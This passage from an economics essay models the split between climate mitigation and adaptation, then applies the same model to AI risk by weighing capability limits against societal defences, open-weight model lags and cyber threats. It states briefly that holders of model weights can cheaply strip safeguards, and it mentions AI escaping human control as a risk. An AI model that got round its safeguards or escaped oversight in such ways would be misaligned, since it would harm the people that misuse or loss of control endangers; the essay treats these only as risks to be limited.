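The cap hardly changes the total cost, because it removes only the last units of protection, whose benefits barely exceeded their cost. Mitigation becomes slightly more valuable, because 70% of gross damages now remain after adaptation, up from 62.5%.

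The extra loss adds 2 to the benefit of every unit of mitigation, whatever the level of protection. The planner therefore cuts emissions more, leaving less damage for adaptation to prevent. Protection then falls, which makes mitigation even more valuable. The best m is higher than it would be if adaptation were impossible.

Part of this effect occurs because gross damages rise from 6% to 8% of GDP. In the fourth row, gross damages stay at 6% of GDP, but adaptation cannot prevent a third of them. P is then the share of the other two thirds that adaptation prevents. The best m still rises to 0.52, well above its level under the cap.

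Overlooking the extra loss is also a bigger mistake than overlooking the cap. A planner who overlooks the cap and keeps m at 0.375 loses 0.01% of GDP, while one who overlooks the extra loss and keeps the original policy loses 0.31%, about thirty times as much. A modeller would therefore do better to find out which damages adaptation can't reduce than to estimate the exact cap on P.

### Six restrictions on adaptation

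De Bruin and Dellink used a recalibrated AD-DICE to study adaptation that is too weak, too strong or too late. The present value of mitigation costs, adaptation costs and residual damages is 0.9% of output with the best adaptation and 1.5% with none. They then imposed six restrictions, each in weak, medium and strong forms.

| Restriction | Possible cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on adaptation spending | Governments can't raise the money | Little harm, even at half the average optimal spending |
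| Limit on P | People lack information or underestimate the risk | Similar pattern, since low levels of adaptation already prevent much of the damage |
| Limit on residual damages | People refuse to accept losses or leave their homes | Total costs up to three times as high |
| No adaptation in the first decades | Slow politics and construction | Second most harmful restriction in its weak form, a 30-year delay |
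| P can change only slowly | Knowledge and equipment take time to build up | Somewhat higher costs |
| Adaptation loses its effect as temperature rises | Tipping points | Most harmful restriction in its weak form |

The ranking depends partly on de Bruin and Dellink's definition of "weak", which they admit is somewhat ad hoc. The weak spending limit equals the average optimal amount, so it matters only in decades when the planner wants to spend more than that, while a 30-year delay rules out all adaptation until it ends.

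The spending limit does little harm because the cheapest measures prevent so much damage. In the two-lever example, raising a cap on P from 0 to 0.1 saves 0.21% of GDP, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.375 saves only 0.02%. Soft limits are therefore most costly for people who can hardly adapt at all. AD-DICE can't show this because it has a single region, so it applies the same limit to rich and poor countries.

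Too much adaptation can be worse than none. When de Bruin and Dellink allowed no residual damages, total costs tripled, whereas no adaptation raised them by only two-thirds. In the two-lever example, the cheapest way to eliminate all damage costs 5% of GDP, compared with 4.2% for mitigation alone. A planner who can't change P over time chooses a constant P of 0.25, compared with an average of 0.44 when P can vary, because too much protection costs more than too little.

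This result depends on what counts as damage. De Bruin and Dellink give the example of people who stay in a disaster area because of strong ties to home. If those ties are worth more than a sea wall costs, building the wall is sensible, and it looks wasteful because AD-DICE leaves the value of home out of its damages.

### When mitigation can make up the difference

De Bruin and Dellink also compared a planner who knows about each restriction with one who sets emissions cuts as if adaptation were perfect. Ignoring a restriction can double the harm it does. In the two-lever example, ignoring a cap on P increases the harm from the cap by 56%, whatever its level.

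Adjusting mitigation helps most when adaptation spending or P is capped. It hardly helps when adaptation is delayed, because extra emissions cuts lower temperatures only after the delay has ended. The journal version, *How harmful are restrictions on adapting to climate change?* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2011), likewise concludes that mitigation can compensate for some restrictions but not all.

The working paper is inconsistent about how much it matters that adaptation may lose its effect in a hotter climate. This restriction changes the best emissions path more than any other, with far larger cuts in the early decades. In its results, the paper reports that these larger cuts barely raise welfare, but in its conclusions it lists the restriction among the most harmful to ignore. The welfare finding comes directly from the simulations, but it applies to the medium form of the restriction, in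 which adaptation fails only at 5°C. The extra cuts could be more valuable if adaptation failed at a lower temperature.

### Residual damages in Africa and India

Residual damages can be large even without a hard limit to adaptation. In AD-MERGE 2.0, global climate costs in 2100 are below 2% of GDP if countries meet all their announced pledges and adapt optimally. But Amirmoeini and colleagues find that residual damages still exceed 3% of GDP in Africa and India, and 1.5% in the Middle East and Other Asia.

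The model's published parameters suggest different reasons for the high figures in Africa and India.

| | Africa | India |
|---|---|---|
| Gross damages at 2°C (% of GDP) | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Residual damages with the best adaptation (% of GDP) | above 3 | above 3 |
| Highest P consistent with these figures | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| P with protective capital and flow spending each at 0.1% of output | 0.65 | 0.07 |

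Before adaptation, Africa's damages are very high, and adaptation can remove most of them. India's are less than half as large, but each dollar spent on protection there prevents much less damage. This fits Amirmoeini and colleagues' conclusion that India gains substantially from stronger mitigation and Africa from adaptation.

India's low protection may reflect the model's calibration more than conditions in India. The same spending gives a P of 0.91 in Other Asia, a region that includes Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. India shares many of its neighbours' climate risks, so the large gap needs an explanation. India's residual damages would be much lower if protection there worked even half as well as in Other Asia.

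The model omits farming and ecosystems, but the IPCC's examples of limits to adaptation include small farmers, staple crops and coral reefs. The regional figures therefore leave out much of the damage that is hardest to prevent.

### Losses that money replaces poorly

Even a model that included reefs and forests would have to express their loss in dollars. Most IAMs then treat a dollar of damage to nature like any other, so an extra dollar of consumption fully makes up for it. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, object to this assumption of perfect substitutability. If growth brings more mobile phones while clean water and wildlife become scarcer, each remaining unit of nature should become more valuable relative to phones.

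The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily consumption can replace nature. With the standard utility function for imperfect substitutes,

Growth in the relative price of nature = (growth in consumption − growth in nature) / σ

If σ is 0.5, consumption grows by 2% a year and the amount of nature stays the same, the relative price of nature rises by about 4% a year. At a discount rate of 4%, the rising price cancels the discounting, so losing a forest worth $1 million today counts for about $1 million even if the loss happens in a century. If consumption could perfectly substitute for nature, the forest's relative price would not rise, and the same loss would count for only about $20,000. If σ were 0.5 and nature also shrank by 1% a year, its relative price would rise by about 6% a year, and losing the same forest later would count for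 more than losing it now.

Hoel and Sterner, in *Discounting and relative prices in assessing future environmental damages*, also find that rising relative prices can offset or even reverse the effect of discounting. They add that scarcity also affects the discount rate, so subtracting the rate of price increase from the discount rate gives only an approximate answer.

Sterner and Persson applied the idea to the dispute over the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government that put the damage from unchecked emissions at 5–20% of consumption, now and forever. Critics attributed this estimate to the report's low discount rate of 1.4%. According to *An Even Sterner Review* (2009), a blog post that shares its title with their article, Sterner and Persson put an elasticity of 0.5 into DICE and kept Nordhaus's much higher 3% discount rate on future welfare. They conclude that rising relative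 prices could justify even stricter limits on greenhouse gases than those the Stern Review discussed. Their result depends on both the elasticity and larger damages to nature than DICE normally includes.

*Use and non-use value of nature and the social cost of carbon* (Bastien-Olvera and Moore, 2021) adds a stock of natural capital that warming can damage. In the model, nature supports economic production and provides services that people use directly. It also has non-use value, such as the satisfaction of knowing that a species exists or that later generations will inherit it. Ordinary goods can replace ecosystem services fairly well but are a much poorer substitute for non-use value. The emissions path that maximises welfare in this model limits warming to 1.5°C in 2100, compared with 2.6°C on the optimal path in the latest DICE.

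Including natural capital can also have a smaller effect. In *Beneath the trees*, it raises the social cost of carbon by only 12% compared with a standard DICE-type model. That result is highly sensitive to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace natural capital in production. This elasticity can therefore matter more than whether a model includes nature at all, and modellers cannot estimate it from market prices for species that are not traded.

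It also affects the split between mitigation and adaptation. Suppose that in the two-lever example, the loss that adaptation can't reduce is damage to nature worth 1% of GDP. The best policy is then m = 0.53 and P = 0.28. If incomes double while the physical loss of nature stays the same and other damages remain the same share of GDP, the best policy depends on σ.

| After incomes double | Price of nature | Loss of nature (% of GDP) | Best m | Best P |
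|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| σ = 0.5 | Four times as high | 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

Economic growth lowers the optimal emissions cut if money can replace nature, and raises it if money is a poor substitute. Schelling's argument that development protects people from climate change is strongest for hunger and disease, and much weaker for reefs and rainforests.

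All these calculations assume that some amount of money would make up for the loss. People who lose their whole country to the sea may not accept any amount, and modelers then have no figure to enter for that loss in a cost-benefit model. A government that thinks no amount would be enough can instead set a limit on warming and use the model to find the cheapest way to stay below it.

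## What such a model implies for AI risk spending

Governments face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. They can restrict which AI systems companies build and who may use them, or help society cope with systems that have already spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares the restrictions to climate mitigation and the help with coping to climate adaptation. The comparison is in a footnote and the paper doesn't build a model from it, but it is close enough to try the two-lever example on AI.

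### Capability limits and societal defences

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps. A company develops a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. In their main illustration, a criminal uses a new AI model to write emails that trick employees into giving access to a company's systems. The initial harm is the break-in, and the wider effects could include the sale of stolen weapons designs to another state.

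Capability limits change which AI capabilities companies build or who can use them. A developer can decide not to build a dangerous capability, train a model to refuse harmful requests, or release the model to a few users first. Societal defences reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Bernardi and colleagues divide these defences into three kinds, according to the stage at which they interrupt the chain of events leading to harm.

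| Kind of defence | What it reduces | Against deceptive emails | Against cyberattacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Dangerous use | Making staff names and contact details harder to find | Agreements to track and prosecute attackers across borders |
| Defend | Initial harm, once someone tries | Staff training and warnings about suspicious messages | AI tools that find and patch security flaws |
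| Remedy | Wider effects, after the initial harm | False documents that mislead a buyer of stolen files | Backup power for hospitals and plans for restarting the grid |

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedies multiply. Suppose avoidance prevents 20% of attacks, defence stops 30% of the rest, and remedies remove 25% of the damage from those that succeed. The remaining harm is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 42% of the original, so the protection level P is 0.58.

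Avoidance and defence against AI risks often make a loss less likely, whereas climate adaptation mainly makes losses smaller. So the argument that a cautious planner should favour adaptation because it limits the size of a disaster applies mostly to remedies.

The line between limits and defences is not always clear. Bernardi and colleagues count training methods that make a model's outputs safer as a capability limit, but they list efforts to make AI systems act as people wish among the defences against losing control of AI. Anyone adding up spending on each side would have to decide where such research belongs.

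### Matching the parts of the model

| Climate model | Closest AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Development and spread of AI capabilities | Capabilities have no common unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide |
| Gross damages | Harm if society did nothing new to protect itself | People already have police, antivirus software and hospitals |
| Mitigation, m | Capability limits | Limits also block useful applications |
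| Adaptation, P | Societal defences | Attackers can change their methods |
| Residual damages | Harm that gets past the defences | Some of it may be permanent |

No calibrated damage function exists for AI. Economists estimate climate damages by comparing hot years with ordinary ones and warm places with cool ones. Advanced AI has a short history and reaches many countries at nearly the same time, which leaves much less to compare. Bernardi and colleagues also think the ways AI contributes to harm are far more indirect and unpredictable than the causes of climate change. DICE-AI doesn't provide a damage function for AI, because it concerns AI's effect on the climate.

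The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with shocks from advanced AI. These could help a government find weak points, but modeling the split also requires an estimate of how much harm the next dollar of preparation would prevent.

What the two-lever example implies about AI therefore depends on its assumptions. The example keeps its earlier values for gross damages (6% of GDP) and the cost curves, and no evidence supports those values for AI, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size.

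### Limits that only partly work

Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons why capability limits may not be enough. Some developers release models without safeguards. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Thieves can steal weights and insiders can leak them. The weights of Meta's Llama model, for example, leaked online a week after the company offered them to researchers.

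Falling training costs add to the problem, because a rule aimed at a few large developers would eventually have to cover many small ones. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of that.

Suppose that each unit of effort on capability limits achieves only 30% of its aim. If m now stands for effort, the bill becomes

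Bill = 6(1 − 0.3m)(1 − P) + 5m² + 5P²

and the planner's two conditions become

10m = 1.8(1 − P) and 10P = 6(1 − 0.3m)

The best effort on limits falls from 0.375 to 0.07, and the best level of defences rises from 0.375 to 0.59.

| Share of their aim that limits achieve | Best effort on limits | Best level of defences | Spending on limits (% of GDP) | Spending on defences (% of GDP) | Total bill (% of GDP) |
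|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.75 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.32 | 4.03 |
| 30% | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 1.72 | 4.17 |

Most of the fall in effort on limits comes directly from their lower effectiveness. If defences stayed at 0.375, the best effort on limits would still drop to 0.11. Weak limits also leave more harm for defences to prevent, and the extra defences make limits slightly less valuable.

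Making limits work better, for example by protecting model weights from theft, could be worth far more than the planner spends on limits. Raising the effectiveness of limits from 30% to 70% lowers the bill by 0.14% of GDP, about five times the spending on limits in the last row.

In this example, overestimating how well limits work costs more than underestimating it. A planner who expects them to work fully and chooses 0.375 for both measures pays 4.73% of GDP if they achieve only 30% of their aim, which is 0.56% more than necessary. A planner who expects them to achieve 30% when they work fully pays 0.29% more than necessary.

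That comparison assumes that defences work as planned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". If defences achieved 30% of their aim and limits worked fully, the best policy would be the reverse of the one above, with 0.59 for limits and 0.07 for defences. If both achieved only 30%, the planner would choose 0.17 for each, and the cost would be 5.69% of GDP, not much less than the cost of doing nothing.

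### Defences that protect everyone

A sea wall protects one country's coast, but many defences against AI misuse help people everywhere. When a company fixes a flaw in widely used software, every user can install the patch. A laboratory that detects a new virus early can warn the whole world. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, as it does with emissions cuts.

In the ten-country example, sharing the benefit of defences equally left both measures at about 0.06 and raised the cost from 4.14% to 5.37% of GDP. The same figures apply to ten self-interested actors facing AI risk, and the table adds an intermediate case.

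| Who benefits from an actor's defences | Limits | Defences | Bill (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that actor | 0.025 | 0.585 | 4.14 |
| Half for that actor, half split among all ten | 0.04 | 0.32 | 4.44 |
| All ten equally | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5.37 |
| Any of these, if the actors cooperate | 0.375 | 0.375 | 3.75 |

Cooperation is worth 0.39% of GDP when defences are private and 1.62% when they are fully shared. Governments can be left to pay for their own hospitals' backup generators, but disease surveillance needs joint funding. A large country would gain more than a tenth of the benefit, so it would supply more than in the example.

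Some defences depend on the least careful participant rather than the average one. Firms that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this screening among its examples of resilience. But if nine firms refuse an order, the customer can try a tenth that doesn't screen. So a rule that binds every supplier may prevent more harm than extra money for the firms that already screen.

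### Harm that nobody can undo

A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but human extinction cannot be reversed. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that less extreme harm can become permanent if society responds too late. In their example, a labour market disruption leads to political instability, which would be harder to reverse than the early job losses.

Harm that defences can't prevent strengthens the case for limits, just as climate losses that adaptation can't reduce strengthen the case for cutting emissions. In the climate version of the example, an extra expected loss of 2% of GDP that only mitigation could reduce raised the best mitigation effort, m, to 0.69. But if limits achieve just 30% of their aim, the same loss raises the best effort on them only from 0.07 to 0.14. The extra loss would have to reach almost 10% of GDP before the planner put as much effort into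 these limits as in the original example, where limits are fully effective.

A risk can justify weak limits only if its expected loss is very large. An argument for strict limits needs evidence about both how bad the harm could be and how well the limits would work.

### How much to spend in total

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates the total a society should spend to make extinction from AI less likely. People in the model give up some consumption for a period of about ten years, and the risk arrives once, at the end. Spending lowers the probability of extinction according to

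Risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and α determines how quickly money removes it. People should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption is worth as much as the improvement in their chance of survival. Jones rewrites this condition as

s / (1 − s) = η × risk × value of life

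Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and η is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times the average person's yearly consumption. If the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, multiplying the two by 180 gives an s of 0.018, so spending about 1.8% of GDP would be worthwhile.

The full calculation gives much larger figures. In the baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk, which spending could reduce to 0.5% at most, and that spending a full year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%.

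| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Equal concern for one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 |

In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls when spending is very ineffective, because it achieves too little, and also when it is very effective, because less is needed.

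Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mainly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, so they are not the probability that a given budget is right. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

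The model has only one kind of spending, so it can't show how to divide money between capability limits and defences. But it suggests how large the irreversible loss in the two-lever example might be. At Jones's values, a 1% chance of extinction is equivalent to losing 1.2 years of GDP, or 12% of GDP a year for ten years. If only capability limits could reduce that loss, the best level of effort on them would be 0.45, even if they achieved only 30% of their aim. If disease surveillance and better cybersecurity could also prevent extinction, more of the money should go to them.

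The risk can also justify waiting. Jones cites a 2024 paper in which Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that delaying a transformative technology can be best if the harm it does is irreversible. A developer can always publish a model's weights later but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example when patients die before AI helps to find a treatment.

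Figures on actual spending would help show whether the current split between mitigation and adaptation is far from the best one. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. A comparable percentage for AI would depend heavily on what counts as adaptation, since ordinary budgets for public health and computer security also protect against AI misuse. Bernardi and colleagues say that work on the risks of more advanced AI focuses mainly on capability limits, and they call for more spending on adaptation. In the model's terms, they believe the next dollar would prevent more harm if spent on adaptation, but they don't estimate how much harm it would prevent in either use.

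### How long capability limits last

The climate comparison is weakest on timing. Emissions cuts take decades to reduce damage, so the planner in climate models starts them early and can postpone much of the adaptation. A limit on AI, such as a company withholding a model, takes effect immediately but weakens as other developers catch up. Many defences take longer to put in place. Hospitals have to replace old computer systems, for example, and governments have to build networks for detecting disease.

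If money should go first to whatever takes longest to work, the order of spending may reverse. Society would start building defences before a dangerous capability arrived and use capability limits to delay its spread until the defences were ready.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in the leading models and its wider spread. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The time by which open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading models gives a rough estimate of the buffer's length.

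Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched an open model's overall score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does the research group Epoch AI in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives earlier overall figures.

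| Source | What it measures | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | Overall capability, best open model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Overall capability, best US open model | December 2026 | 177 days |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
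| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The 93 days refer to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. This is the better guide to the buffer because attackers could download the model from that day. Barry's cybersecurity figure predates that release.

These lags only approximate the time available. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case they could warn defenders sooner. A general score also doesn't show when a particular dangerous capability spreads. Even so, a few months is far shorter than the decades over which countries can build sea walls.

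To illustrate the value of a longer buffer, suppose attackers cause $1 billion of damage a month once they have a new capability. Defenders start a 12-month programme when the capability first appears in a leading model. The programme reduces the damage in proportion to its progress and prevents all of it when complete.

| Length of the buffer | Damage before the defences are complete |
|---|---|
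| None | $6.0 billion |
| 3 months | $3.4 billion |
| 6 months | $1.5 billion |
| 9 months | $0.4 billion |
| 12 months | None |

Extending the buffer from three months to six cuts the total damage by more than half. If nobody builds defences, attackers still cause $1 billion of damage every month once the buffer ends. But limits and defences are mild substitutes in the strict sense, because the first three months of delay save $3 billion without the defence programme and $2.6 billion with it.

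Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, or researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. In the example, starting the programme three months sooner saves as much as delaying the spread by three months, and nobody has to wait for useful applications.

A recent case shows what defenders can do with a buffer. In 2026, Anthropic gave trusted defenders limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic publication, that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A comparable open-weight model arrived within about five months.

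After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it. In October 2026, a surge of newly disclosed vulnerabilities strained the people who respond to cyberattacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. The limited release gave defenders a useful start, but five months was not enough to finish the work.

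### Attackers who respond to defences

Criminals look for the easiest target, so defences can divert their attacks elsewhere, whereas a town's sea wall doesn't divert a storm. Suppose half of the blocked attacks move to equally valuable targets without protection. Each unit of defence then prevents only half as much harm. In the two-lever example, the best level of defences falls from 0.375 to 0.13, and the best effort on limits rises to 0.56.

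Self-interested actors may also spend too much on defences that divert attackers to others and too little on defences that everyone shares. A bank that drives hackers to another bank, for example, gets the full benefit of fewer attacks on itself, while society gains much less.

Defences can even help attackers, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that AI could use such fixes to build attacks before users received the update. Money spent installing updates faster may therefore be worth more than money spent finding more flaws.

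Some attackers give up rather than look for another way in when success becomes unlikely or punishment more certain, so defences can prevent more harm than they block directly. AI can also help both attackers and defenders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance between offensive and defensive capabilities as uncertain. A model would need separate estimates for different threats, since hackers can switch targets much more easily than someone trying to obtain a rare virus can.

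### Useful applications that limits prevent

A wind turbine can replace the electricity from a coal plant, but there is often no substitute for the benefits lost by limiting an AI capability. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing a model's knowledge of virology, which could make a biological attack harder but could also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes other benefits that strict limits on open models could put at risk. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that works on their phones without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so these are favourable examples. Governments could also limit the most capable models while exempting small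 ones like these.

To include lost benefits in the two-lever example, suppose complete limits would deprive society of useful applications worth B, and partial limits would lose a proportionate share of that value. This adds B × m to the total cost.

| Benefits lost under complete limits, B (% of GDP) | Best effort on limits | Best level of defences | Total bill (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
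| 1 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.19 |
| 2.4 or more | 0 | 0.60 | 4.20 |

Without defences, some effort on limits would be worthwhile for any B below 6. With defences, the planner would abandon limits altogether once the benefits at stake reached only 2.4% of GDP. This result favours narrow limits, such as restricting access to the most dangerous biological knowledge while leaving the rest of the model available. The result assumes that defences can reduce all the harm. An irreversible loss of the kind Jones studies could outweigh much larger benefits.

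### Nonproliferation and resilience

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for nonproliferation, a policy of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious actors. According to Toner, they want governments to track advanced chips, companies to secure their model weights, and developers to build in safeguards against misuse. The case for nonproliferation is strongest where one successful attack could kill millions of people, because defences that stop most attacks would still leave a very large expected loss.

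Toner agrees that the danger is real but doubts that nonproliferation can work for long. A new level of capability may require a huge computing cluster at first, but within a couple of years a gaming chip in a laptop may be enough. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Epoch AI's 2025 findings support this concern, since models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched models that had been the best available a year or less before.

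Toner therefore distinguishes between limiting the most advanced systems and preventing anyone from getting a fixed level of capability. Export controls on chips may reduce the number of developers who can train a leading model, because training one takes a very large cluster, but they can't stop someone from running an older model on a few chips at home. Toner supports short delays in releasing dangerous capabilities, as long as society uses the time to build defences.

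The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on defences, arguing in 2025 that AI is a normal technology and that policy should mainly aim at resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses nuclear nonproliferation to illustrate how much effort restricting a technology can take. Nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although inspectors could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. Chips are a weaker bottleneck for AI misuse once small systems can run a dangerous model.

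Recent events support the emphasis on defences in cybersecurity. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned about AI-assisted attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interpreted the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer thought they could confine these capabilities to benign users. The open-weight models released since then make this interpretation more plausible. Limits on models that are already public can do little, so the next dollar spent on that threat probably does more good if it funds faster patching and recovery.

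The answer could differ for a capability that only a few companies have. Limits then cover most of its users, and a delay of even a few months may let defenders prevent a large share of the damage. A longer delay may be justified for biological threats than for cyberattacks, since vaccines and disease monitoring take time to build and a single failure could do far more harm.

Toner warns that very fast AI progress could overwhelm this strategy, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years. She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people. Defences might prevent little of the loss from that risk, in which case much more of the money in the two-lever example would go to limits, provided that the limits work.
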